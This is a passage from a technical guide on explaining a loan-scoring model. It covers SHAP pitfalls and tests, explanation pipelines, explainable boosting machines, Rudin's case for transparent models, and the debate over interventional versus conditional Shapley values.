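For log-odds, this check compares −0.847 with 0.3 and fails. Applying the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), to the total gives 0.3, which confirms that the unit is the problem. Applying the function to each value separately doesn't produce contributions to a probability. Interpret-Community, a Microsoft package that extends InterpretML, has an option that scales log-odds attributions to probabilities, but according to the package's documentation, the scaling is approximate.

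SHAP's built-in additivity check can't replace this test because it runs only on the model's raw output. It passes even when the attributions are in log-odds and the reader wanted probabilities.

When the check fails, a constant gap suggests that the base value is wrong, while gaps that vary from row to row suggest a problem with the attributions. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, written for an older version, reports a gap of 0.5 on 2,557 of roughly 2,560 rows, because SHAP had added the model's initial output, 0.5, to the expected value. Switching the check off hides both kinds of problem. A developer who switched it off to get a project's tests to run noted in a GitHub issue that the attributions might then be inaccurate.

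### Preprocessing outside the wrapper

A deployed model rarely receives data as people entered it. A lender's system might take a salary in pounds and convert it before calling the model. If the wrapper contains the model but not the conversion, an analyst can pass the wrapper raw salaries by mistake.

Suppose the loan model is a decision tree that splits on whether H is greater than 0.5. Every salary in pounds is greater than 0.5, so the tree treats everybody as a high earner, and no error is raised. Replacing one salary with another never changes the output, so SHAP gives salary an attribution of exactly 0. The analyst might then report that the model ignores income. The additivity test still passes if its decision score comes from the same faulty wrapper.

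The expected scores should therefore come from the live system's records:

```
assert score(raw_rows) ≈ scores recorded by the live system
```

The test data should include rows on both sides of every important threshold. An applicant with a salary of £15,000 and no missed payment should score 0.3, but the faulty wrapper returns 0.9. It returns the right score for an applicant on £30,000, so a test using only that applicant would miss the fault.

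The simplest fix is to put the conversion inside the wrapper, so that the explanation is in terms of salary in pounds. OmniXAI encourages this by making preprocessing an argument of the explainer. A wrapper doesn't suit SHAP's tree routine, which needs the tree model itself. There the analyst has to convert the applicants' data and the background data first, and can use `display_data` to show the original salaries on the chart.

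### One-hot columns as separate features

Many models can't use categories directly, so developers apply one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with a column of zeros and ones for each possible value. An explainer that receives the encoded table treats each column as a separate feature.

Suppose a developer records payment history in two columns, "no missed payment" and "missed payment", and the new model relies equally on both but gives every real applicant the same score as before. For the refused applicant, the −0.25 for payment history splits into −0.125 for each column, and salary keeps its +0.15. A chart that ranks features by the size of their contributions then puts salary first, although payment history as a whole still matters more.

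Encoding also leads to impossible applicants. A masker that hides one payment column and leaves the other visible can produce an applicant with both a missed payment and no missed payment. The model still scores this applicant, and the score goes into the average.

A comparison of names catches the error before anybody sees a chart:

```
assert feature_names == ["salary", "payment history", "contract"]
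```

If the names are wrong, the analyst can move the encoding inside the wrapper, so that the masker changes the original category and never creates impossible combinations. With a tree routine, the usual alternative is to add up the attributions afterwards. Alibi can do this if the analyst specifies where each group of columns starts and how many columns it has. In the loan example, the sum is −0.25, the same as before. But adding up separate Shapley values can give a different result from hiding the whole group at once, and the calculation still includes impossible applicants.

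### The wrong class

Some classifiers return a probability for every class. If the loan model returned 0.7 for "refuse" and 0.3 for "approve", SHAP would produce attributions for both. With two classes, these attributions are equal in size and opposite in sign. The missed payment contributes −0.25 to approval and +0.25 to refusal, while the salary contributes +0.15 to approval and −0.15 to refusal. An analyst who mistook the refusal attributions for the approval ones would tell the applicant that a higher salary counted against them.

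The shape of SHAP's output depends on the model. For a random forest, the array has a third dimension for the class. For an XGBoost classifier with two classes, it has only applicants and features. Version 0.45.0 also changed the return type from a list with one table per class to a single array, so in older code `shap_values[1]`, which used to select the second class, now selects the second applicant.

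A test for a model with one output per class should look up the class by name and check the shape as well as the total:

```
k = position of "approve" in the model's own list of classes
assert values.shape == (n_applicants, n_features, n_classes)
assert base_values[0, k] + sum(values[0, :, k]) ≈ 0.3
```

The wrong class gives a total of 0.7. The test applicant's score should be well away from 0.5, because at 0.5 both classes would give the same total. Class names that the analyst types in help only if they are in the right order. Interpret-Community's documentation, for example, says class names should follow the order of the model's output.

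### A smaller background than the analyst supplied

SHAP's standard masker for tables uses at most 100 background rows by default and samples from anything larger, so an analyst who passes 10,000 rows gets an explanation based on 100. The limit is useful because running time grows with the number of background rows. But sampling changes the base value, and therefore the total that the attributions add up to.

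The loan model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the population, so the mean of 100 random applicants typically differs from the population mean of 0.4 by about 0.03. The refused applicant's score is only 0.1 below the population mean, so the amount to be divided among the features can easily change by a third depending on the sample. Running the explanation again won't reveal the problem, because SHAP's sampling function uses a fixed random seed by default and draws the same rows from the same table.

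SHAP's developers disagreed about how prominently to report the sampling. In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, CloseChoice (2024) proposed a warning, arguing that changing what the user had supplied without at least a message was bad practice. A reviewer replied that sampling probably happens in most runs, so a visible warning would annoy people. Another user reported that the tree explainer reduced the data to 100 rows whatever they tried. CloseChoice replied that it shouldn't and asked for a reproducible example.

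According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.52.0, from May 2026, settled on an informational message. Python hides messages at that level by default, so most users still won't see it unless they change their logging settings. The additivity test doesn't help either, because the attributions add up correctly from the sampled base value. The analyst has to compare the base value with the full background data:

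```
assert base_value ≈ mean(score(all_background_rows))
```

If the gap is too large, the analyst can build the masker explicitly with a higher `max_samples` and rerun the test. The test will also fail if the two sides of the comparison are in different units.

Alibi's tree explainer warns the analyst when there are more than 1,000 background rows, but reduces them only if asked and records in the metadata whether it did. According to ModelOriented's change log, the R function `kernelshap` has since 2024 drawn 200 background rows from the cases to be explained if the analyst supplies no background data and there are at least 50 such cases. A lender that explained only its refusals this way would get a base value of about 0.23, the mean score of refused applicants in the loan example. The applicant with a score of 0.3 would then appear to be above average.

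Version 0.52.0 also corrected how SHAP's GPU code handles missing values in XGBoost models, so a lender that uses that code should include some applicants with missing data when it tests an upgrade.

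## The recommended order of steps, starting with a transparent model

An explainer that passes all these tests still returns only the kind of explanation the analyst asks for, so somebody has to decide which methods to run and in what order. Belle and Papantonis wrote in 2020 that there was no established way of combining techniques into a pipeline. They proposed what they called a reasonable base case:

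1. If explainability is essential, try transparent models first.
2. If these perform badly, or become so complex that they are no longer easy to explain, use an opaque model.
3. Use feature attribution to estimate how much each feature influenced one prediction.
4. Use a simplification method, such as a surrogate model, to see whether the same features matter globally.
5. Use a local explanation to see how small changes to the case affect the output.
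6. Plot the output against some of the important features.

Belle and Papantonis expect teams to adjust this list to their application. They ran no experiments on the order, and they warn that without experimental comparisons the frameworks in their paper give only an intuitive picture. They also assume the data is already clean. The second step is the vaguest, because they don't specify how large a loss of accuracy would justify an opaque model.

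### Jane's chain of questions

Jane, the loan data scientist in the same paper's story, follows a different order. She tries several transparent models, finds them too inaccurate, and settles on a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that each learn from a different part of the data. She then computes SHAP values for one decision, mainly because SHAP is popular. After that, she chooses each step in response to her colleagues' questions.

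They first worry that the model relies too much on salary and may handle low earners badly. Jane can't settle this with SHAP values, because they describe the application as it stands. She draws an individual conditional expectation plot, which varies one applicant's salary and holds everything else fixed, and a partial dependence plot, which averages these curves over many applicants. For the rejection that the bank's experts dispute, she uses a counterfactual, which points to the single missed payment.

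Jane's colleagues want guidance on similar applications, so she uses anchors. They also have doubts about noisy training records, which leads her to deletion diagnostics. These measure how the model changes when she leaves out particular training cases. Removing the noisy records would not hurt performance, although some records could shift the boundary between approval and refusal considerably. Finally, as an extra layer of protection, her colleagues ask for rules that describe the whole model, and Jane extracts them from the forest's trees with a method called inTrees.

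The two orders compare as follows, once the team has chosen an opaque model:

| Position | Base case | Jane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Feature attribution | Feature attribution |
| 2 | Simplification | Individual and average effect plots |
| 3 | Local explanation | Counterfactuals |
| 4 | Visualisation | Anchors |
| 5 | – | Deletion diagnostics |
| 6 | – | Rules for the whole model |

A team following the base case looks at the whole model second, whereas Jane does so last. Her order comes naturally from answering questions as they arise, but it is risky. If the rules had shown that the forest was using something unlawful, the bank would have had to replace the model, and her earlier explanations would have become useless.

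One of the inTrees rules in the paper approves customers with an income above £20,000 and no missed payments. The rule applies to 80% of customers in the paper but only 25% of applicants in the loan example, and it is never wrong in either. The share of cases a rule covers therefore depends on who applies as well as on the model.

### What later proposals add

Biecek and Burzykowski, in a draft of their book *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), start from three requirements for any prediction. People should be able to verify how strong the evidence for it is, see which variables affect it and by how much, and work out how it would change if those variables changed. The first requirement has no counterpart in the base case. The book arranges its methods in a stack with two sides, one for a single prediction and one for a whole dataset, and the methods in each lower layer address more detailed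 questions. The dataset side begins with measures of the model's performance, followed by variable importance, average curves and an analysis of the errors.

*The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) turns this stack into a formal grammar, a set of rules for which explanation can follow which. The paper demonstrates the grammar on a model that estimates footballers' market value and puts Cristiano Ronaldo's at €38 million. An attribution shows that age is the only feature lowering his value. The analyst then varies his age and finds that the estimate differs more than threefold between the extremes. A histogram of players' ages adds useful information that neither earlier step would have revealed. It shows that the model had few players of Ronaldo's age to learn from, since most are younger, so it may be unreliable for players like him. The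 analyst then checks whether age has the same effect for other players, compares this with the raw data, and ends with the most important features overall.

Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether extra explanations help. They asked 30 people, mostly students with some experience of machine learning, to judge whether a model had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 hospital patients. The model was wrong about half of them. The results were:

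| Explanations on screen | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- |
| One attribution chart | 52.2% |
| Plus a curve for the most important feature | 63.6% |
| Plus Shapley values and a second curve | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the first added curve. The final additions made participants less accurate on three of the 12 patients, and 15 of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks mentioned the extra mental effort. Everybody saw the charts in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from spending longer on each patient. The study supports pairing an attribution with a curve more than showing people everything available.

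Two other proposals widen the scope. Paterakis and colleagues divide what needs explaining into six components: the five stages in their question bank, from data to model quality, and the channel that communicates the explanation. All the methods in the base case fall under model output. Paterakis and colleagues are particularly concerned with the hand-off between engineers and decision-makers. An engineer may consider a ranked list of features enough of an explanation, while the decision-maker wants to know whether the data are trustworthy and what a feasible intervention would change. Their framework is better for finding omissions than for deciding which method to run next.

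*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a team start with the audience's goals and a way to measure each one, then resolve conflicts between the goals before choosing a method. For example, a driver who has to react to a self-driving car may need an explanation sooner than a detailed one can be computed. The survey also advises running as many model-agnostic methods as possible and comparing them. This is reasonable advice for an analyst, but the hospital study suggests that the analyst shouldn't pass all the results on to the reader.

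The newest proposal is a workflow built around such comparisons. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, describe six steps:

1. Train a model that can be turned into rules, such as a random forest.
2. Extract the rules and merge redundant conditions.
3. Compute attributions with one or more methods.
4. Display rules and attributions together.
5. Look for agreements and contradictions.
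6. Use domain knowledge to resolve the contradictions, then refine the data, rules or choice of explainer and start again.

A test of the workflow on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, used LIME and two ways of computing SHAP values. All three methods and the rules linked long loans and large amounts to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the three methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite effect.

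Such a contradiction can occur even when both explanations are correct. XALIGN counts how many rules use a range of values, while an attribution measures the change in the prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that a split deep in a tree can add rules while affecting very few cases. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both SHAP methods estimate the same kind of quantity. As the developers say, agreement doesn't show that a model is correct or fair.

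The evidence for XALIGN is limited. All three experts who tried it said they could identify the features driving a prediction, but only one said they understood why the model made it. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye and left the refinement in step 6 for future work, so nobody yet knows whether the complete loop improves a model.

### Starting with one case or with the whole model

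Biecek has taught both orders. His book with Burzykowski covers single predictions first, and R-bloggers' *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) also presents the same stack as starting from a single prediction. But the agenda for Biecek's tutorial in *Explanation is a process* (2023) puts global methods first, then local ones, then the interactive combination of the two.

Starting with a local explanation makes sense when somebody has complained about a decision, because the analyst has a specific question and can stop once it is answered. The refused applicant's contract gets an attribution of zero, but the contract could still matter for other applicants, and only a global check can rule that out. *Introduction to Dataset-level Exploration*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, notes that developers can then simplify the model by removing variables that have no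 influence.

The opposite mistake is to apply a global average to an individual, which would double the estimated effect of salary for the refused applicant. An analyst who starts with global explanations therefore still has to examine the individual case.

None of these proposals includes an experiment comparing the two orders. The hospital study slightly supports starting with global explanations, though Baniecki and colleagues didn't design it to test this. Participants were introduced to the data and to global explanations of the model before they judged any patients, and they could consult both throughout. The improvement from 52.2% to 65.8% therefore comes from people who had already seen the global explanations.

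Starting with a global analysis is also practical for a deployed model, because a lender needs to study each version only once and can use the results to interpret thousands of individual decisions. If the analysis reveals a serious fault, the lender can fix it before explaining a decision to any applicant. When handling a complaint, the lender can still start with the individual case, as long as the global results are already available.

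### One pipeline for a deployed model

The following pipeline combines these proposals:

1. *Question.* Write down who needs an explanation, of what, and what they will do with it. This comes from Gomes and colleagues, and the components listed by Paterakis and colleagues help to find questions that an output explanation can't answer.
2. *Transparent benchmark.* Train a transparent model on the same data and compare it with any opaque candidate. This is the start of the base case of Belle and Papantonis.
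3. *Global behaviour.* Measure performance, find the important features and plot their average effects. The order comes from the dataset side of the stack of Biecek and Burzykowski, and the base case contributes simplification.
4. *Single predictions.* Compute attributions for individual cases and pair them with curves. The attributions come from the base case, and the pairing follows Jane's story and the study by Baniecki and colleagues.
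5. *Alternatives and rules.* Find what would reverse a decision, what rule holds nearby and which training cases mattered. All three come from Jane's story.
6. *Checks.* Compare methods that should agree, investigate contradictions, and test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. The comparison comes from Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, while the tests of faithfulness are an addition.
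7. *Operation.* Deliver the explanations, keep records, and return to the first step when the model or its data change. The loop comes from XALIGN and the attention to delivery from Paterakis and colleagues. The record-keeping is an addition.

For each version of the model, the team works through the questions, the benchmark and the global analysis before launch, then computes individual explanations afterwards as people need them. It should complete the checks before anybody relies on the results, even though some can't start until there are explanations to compare.

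### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

For the transparent benchmark, a lender with tabular data could start with an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which InterpretML can train. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes it as a modern generalized additive model, meaning a model that adds up separate contributions from the features. For the loan example it has the form

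score = b + f₁(H) + f₂(N) + f₃(P) + f₄(H, N)

Here b is a constant, f₁ to f₃ are curves that each depend on one feature, and f₄ is a table with one value for each combination of salary and payment history. The analyst can plot every part, and the contributions to an applicant's score are exact because the model calculates the score by adding them up.

The learning algorithm fits the curves in rotation, as it would on the known scores of all eight kinds of applicant:

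1. It predicts the mean score, 0.4, for everybody and calculates the errors.
2. It fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using salary alone. Applicants above £20,000 score 0.2 more than the mean on average and the others 0.2 less, so the tree returns +0.2 and −0.2.
3. It adds a small fraction of these values to the salary curve. If the fraction is a tenth, the curve moves to +0.02 and −0.02.
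4. It recalculates the errors and does the same for payment history, then for the contract, and then returns to salary.

In the second round, the remaining salary effect is 0.18, so the curve moves by another 0.018. After 50 rounds, it is about 0.001 away from its final values of +0.2 and −0.2. The curve for payment history reaches the same values, and the one for the contract stays at zero. Small steps matter more when features are correlated, because with large steps the first feature in the rotation could absorb an effect it shares with later ones.

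The curves alone can't reproduce the scores:

| H | N | Score | Curves alone | Missing amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

This version gets every decision right and accounts for 89% of the variance in the scores, so it could pass a routine accuracy test. But it gives the refused applicant a score of 0.4, which is 0.1 too high.

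The algorithm next holds the curves fixed and looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. It tests each pair with a rough model and ranks the pairs by how much error they would remove. Salary and payment history together would remove all of it, and the two pairs that include the contract would remove none. The algorithm therefore selects the first pair and fits a table to the errors, again in small steps. The table ends up with the values in the last column, and the refused applicant's score becomes

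0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.3

The match is exact, apart from rounding, because only two features affect the score and the table can correct each of their four combinations separately. A model with only curves and pairs could not represent a bonus that applied only to people who met all three conditions. An analyst can also miss an interaction like this one by switching pairs off, or by allowing too few of them on a larger dataset.

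In practice, the lender would train the model on past loans that borrowers either repaid or didn't. For outcomes with two classes, an EBM adds up contributions in log-odds and converts the total to a probability. The loan example still needs the pair term in log-odds, because a higher salary adds 1.35 for somebody with a missed payment and 3.04 for somebody without one.

Each part of an EBM is easy to misread on its own. The salary curve rises by 0.4, although salary has a coefficient of 0.2 in the original formula. The coefficient is the effect for an applicant with a missed payment, while the curve shows the average effect over all applicants. Both describe the same function correctly. To get the effect for one applicant, the reader has to combine the curve with the pair table.

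The Shapley values that SHAP returned for the refused applicant can also be calculated from the same numbers. Splitting the pair's −0.1 equally between its two features gives 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 for salary and −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25 for payment history. The EBM displays this interaction separately, whereas SHAP's output doesn't show it.

A larger EBM is harder to read. Thirty features form 435 possible pairs, and even if the model included only ten of them, ten tables would be a lot to keep in mind alongside 30 curves. Biecek and Burzykowski think the number of coefficients at which a model becomes a black box is, for most people, closer to ten than to a hundred. By that standard, many EBMs are decomposable, since a person can inspect each part, but not simulatable.

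### Accuracy against opaque models

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests. It cites earlier work for this claim, so it is better evidence of the method's reputation than of its likely performance on a particular lender's data.

Results are more mixed for another transparent approach, networks built from logical operations, which *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) tests on 15 datasets. A single logic network was about as accurate as a random forest and an ordinary neural network, but XGBoost had the best average result and the best average rank. On these datasets, switching to the logic network would have lost little accuracy on average compared with a random forest, but more compared with XGBoost.

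Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) argue in *Can AI be Easy?* that developers should use a complex method only if it beats a strong simple one. They cite several software engineering studies in which a complex method's advantage shrank once researchers compared it with a carefully built baseline. Their own toolkit found solutions that reached 85–95% of the best reference result, using fewer than 100 labelled examples and small trees with fewer than ten variables. These were mostly problems such as tuning software, and they limit their claims to software engineering. A lender can also test a simple model, without expecting the same percentages.

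The German Credit results show why a benchmark is useful. The random forest in the XALIGN study classified 75.67% of 300 test applicants correctly. About 70% of the applicants in the dataset are good risks, so approving everybody would score about 70%. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 300 people is about 2.5 percentage points, so a transparent model that scored 74% would be hard to distinguish from the forest. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a lender, which usually loses more from a bad loan than it gains from a good one.

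### Rudin's case for transparent models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), where she urges developers to use interpretable models instead. She first argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the opaque model computes would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the reader can't tell which ones.

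Rudin's second argument is that developers often don't have to give up accuracy for transparency, particularly with tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many models can fit such data about equally well, and she argues that when this set of good models is large, it probably includes a transparent one. Developers may have to work harder to find it, but she thinks they should for decisions about bail, credit or health.

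Belle and Papantonis acknowledge Rudin's criticism of charts that plot accuracy against explainability, but keep using the trade-off for simplicity. They think transparent models often perform worse and that an opaque model with explanations is probably the most reasonable choice when accuracy matters too. Gomes and colleagues call transparency versus performance the most common trade-off designers face. Biecek and Burzykowski write only that transparency may reduce performance. None of them refutes Rudin's argument about tabular data, and the 15-dataset comparison doesn't settle the question either, because a different transparent model might have matched XGBoost.

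A better reply to the argument about faithfulness is that it works against surrogate models but has less force against a direct query, such as rescoring the refused applicant without the missed payment. The result is exact, however complex the model is. It covers only one change to one application, so Rudin could still object that it leaves the rest of the model unexplained, though it may be all the applicant needs.

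Opaque models can also help improve transparent ones. *Summary of Dataset-level Exploration*, another chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book, compares a linear regression with a random forest for apartment prices. The forest suggested a U-shaped relation between the year of construction and the price, which the linear regression did not capture. A developer could add that curve to the regression and keep the model transparent.

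Rudin's argument is strong enough that a lender using tabular data should have to justify choosing an opaque model. Before training anything, the lender should decide how much extra profit or accuracy would justify giving up a model that people can read. It should then tune the EBM as carefully as the XGBoost model and compare the two on several held-out samples. If the difference is too small or changes direction between samples, the lender should deploy the EBM. If XGBoost is clearly better, the lender should look for what the EBM is missing and try adding it. If that fails and the lender deploys XGBoost, it should keep the EBM to compare the two models' curves in the next step.

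## Explaining one prediction with feature attributions

If the lender deploys XGBoost, it has to compute each feature's contribution to an applicant's prediction afterwards, rather than reading it directly from the model as it could with an EBM. Most teams use Shapley values for this. Several of the measures that describe a whole model are averages of these values across cases.

### The Shapley formula on the refused applicant

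Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of the profit they add to each group of colleagues they could join. In a model, the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

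For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the background data. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what feature i adds to the average score once the features in S are known.

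With all eight kinds of applicant as background, the value function for the refused applicant is:

| Features known | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4 |
| Salary | 0.6 |
| Missed payment | 0.2 |
| Contract | 0.4 |
| Salary, missed payment | 0.3 |
| Salary, contract | 0.6 |
| Missed payment, contract | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.3 |

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. The Shapley values are therefore:

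- Salary: (0.6 − 0.4)/3 + (0.3 − 0.2)/6 + (0.6 − 0.4)/6 + (0.3 − 0.2)/3 = +0.15
- Missed payment: (0.2 − 0.4)/3 + (0.3 − 0.6)/6 + (0.2 − 0.4)/6 + (0.3 − 0.6)/3 = −0.25
- Contract: 0, because it never changes the average

These are the values SHAP returned for this applicant, and they add up to 0.3 − 0.4.

The contract makes no difference to the prediction, so the same Shapley values can be calculated from just the two possible orders of salary and the missed payment. If salary comes first, it adds 0.2 and the missed payment then subtracts 0.3. If the missed payment comes first, it subtracts 0.2 and salary then adds 0.1. Each feature's Shapley value is the average of its contributions in the two orders.

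*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that only the Shapley method of dividing the total satisfies. Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value (symmetry). A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero (dummy). If a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models (additivity). Additivity lets software explain a tree ensemble by explaining each tree separately and adding the results.

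A feature's Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing that feature, though the two are easy to confuse. Salary's value is +0.15, but if this applicant's salary fell below £20,000, the score would drop by 0.2. Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model with one feature and the formula 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the mean score is 0, so the feature gets a value of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, although they might conclude from the positive value that raising x further would help.

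### What the background data changes

Suppose the lender uses only approved applicants as background, all of whom have H = 1 and N = 1. The average score with nothing known is now 0.9. Fixing the refused applicant's salary doesn't change the score, since everyone in the background also earns more than £20,000. Fixing the missed payment lowers the score to 0.3. Salary and the contract therefore get 0 and the missed payment gets −0.6, so the total is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

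Both sets of numbers are correct. They account for the difference between the applicant's score of 0.3 and the average of 0.4 when the background is all applicants, or the 0.9 scored by people who get loans when it is approved applicants. The refused applicant probably cares about the second comparison. Kumar and colleagues also point out that the average may not match the score of any case. This is true of the loan example, where the only possible scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.

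Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that when the background doesn't depend on which features are known, each Shapley value is an average of comparisons with one background person at a time. For the refused applicant, the comparisons are:

| Background person | Their score | Salary | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower salary, missed payment | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Higher salary, missed payment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
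| Lower salary, no missed payment | 0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Higher salary, no missed payment | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.25 |

None of the four comparisons gives the average values of +0.15 for salary or −0.25 for the missed payment. An analyst who sees only these averages can't tell that the missed payment makes no difference in half of the comparisons.

The table also shows why a single reference case is risky. Some software uses a row of zeros, which in the loan example describes somebody with a lower salary and a missed payment. The refused applicant's own missed payment therefore gets a value of 0. If the developers had coded a missed payment as 1 instead of 0, the same row would have given it a large negative value. Chen, Covert and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model that includes gender. Being male gets a value of 0 or −10 depending on whether men are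 coded 0 or 1, although the predictions are identical.

Merrick and Taly use the same breakdown to put a confidence interval around each attribution. Across the four comparisons, the missed payment's value has a standard deviation of about 0.26. With a random background of 100 applicants, its attribution therefore has a standard error of about 0.026 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.20. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error falls to 0.008.

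*Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function. In the loan example, the contract gets zero because the model does not use it. The model uses salary heavily, but salary also gets zero when the refused applicant is compared with approved applicants, because their salaries match.

### Features that move together

The value function used so far fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones. Researchers call the resulting Shapley values interventional or marginal. A conditional value function fills in the hidden features using only people who have the same values for the known features. The two functions give the same results when the features are independent, as in the loan example.

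Now suppose that everybody with a salary above £20,000 has a permanent contract and nobody else does, so that P always equals H. The formula for the score stays the same. Under the conditional approach, knowing only that the applicant has a permanent contract now reveals that the salary is above £20,000. The average score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, exactly as it does when salary is known. The attributions become:

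| Value function | Salary | Missed payment | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | +0.150 | −0.250 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.083 | −0.267 | +0.083 |

Both rows add up to −0.1. In the second, the contract shares the credit equally with salary, although the model doesn't use it.

Kumar and colleagues derive this result for any duplicated feature and also find that other features' values can depend on whether the duplicate is included in the explanation. If the lender leaves out the contract, the conditional values go back to −0.25 for the missed payment and +0.15 for salary, compared with +0.167 for salary and contract together. Two auditors would therefore report different values for the missed payment in the same model if only one of them included the contract column, even though it adds no information.

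### The dispute over interventional and conditional values

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" originally defined SHAP values with the conditional function. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so the SHAP software approximated them by assuming that features were independent, which produces interventional values. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation.

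Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that these improvements were a mistake because the approximation was already the right quantity. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the model's inputs. Changing the salary entered into a computer has no effect on the applicant's contract, so an analyst who wants to know what that input does should leave the other inputs alone. The analyst needs no theory of how salaries and contracts affect each other in the real world. They also show that conditional values can be nonzero for a feature the model does not use. In their example, the output equals the first of two features that always match. When both are 1, the second feature gets a conditional value of 0.25 and an interventional value of 0.

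Janzing and colleagues explain that this does not violate the dummy condition, because the condition applies to the value function, and a feature can change a conditional average even if the model never uses it. The mathematical guarantees of Shapley values are weaker than they sound, because they hold for whichever value function the analyst picks and don't help with picking one.

Merrick and Taly show how this could affect an accusation of discrimination. They describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional values are 0.05 for sex and 0.05 for lifting ability, while the interventional values are 0.10 and 0. The conditional values make the model appear to use both features equally, although it uses only sex.

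The best argument for conditional values is also about discrimination. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where lenders used the neighbourhood a person lived in as a stand-in for race. A model could do the same without receiving race as an input. Interventional values would give race exactly zero, which describes the formula correctly but hides the discrimination. Conditional values would give race some credit, because knowing a person's race helps predict the score the model gives them.

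Another weakness of interventional values is that they use the model's scores for people who don't exist. If P always equals H, the calculation still includes applicants with a high salary and no permanent contract. This doesn't matter in the loan model, which ignores the contract. But suppose the model also subtracted 0.2 from the score of anyone with that combination. No real applicant's score would change, and neither would the conditional values. Yet the interventional value of the refused applicant's salary would fall from +0.15 to +0.10, and the contract would get +0.05.

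A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the resulting explanations looked fair. Even when the developer is honest, a model's scores for these cases may be arbitrary because it had no training data for them.

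Conditional values avoid the artificial cases but require an estimate of how all the features depend on each other. With d features there are 2^d sets to condition on, more than a billion for 30 features. Averaging over people who match the applicant exactly soon fails, because there may be nobody else with the same salary to the pound. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider two more flexible approaches the most promising. One is to train a generative model to fill in the missing features, and the other is to train a surrogate to predict the original model's average score from whatever features are known. Either approach adds a second opaque model that the team must also check.

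The estimates also lack good measures of uncertainty. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), shapr offers many conditional estimators but doesn't provide confidence intervals with established coverage for the importances it returns. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the same trade-off between interventional values, which use feature combinations that never occur, and conditional values, which inherit the errors of the density estimate.

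Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Later writers mostly keep using Shapley values despite the problem. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They find that one kind of value works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to realistic combinations. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that it presents as unifying the two approaches.

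Knowledge of cause and effect could also determine how credit is divided among features. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In a model that uses only salary, if the lender declared that salary determines the contract, salary would get +0.167 and the contract zero. Declaring the opposite would swap these values, even though the model doesn't use the contract. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Norsk Regnesentral's Python wrapper for shapr supports causal orderings, so a team can at least try both.

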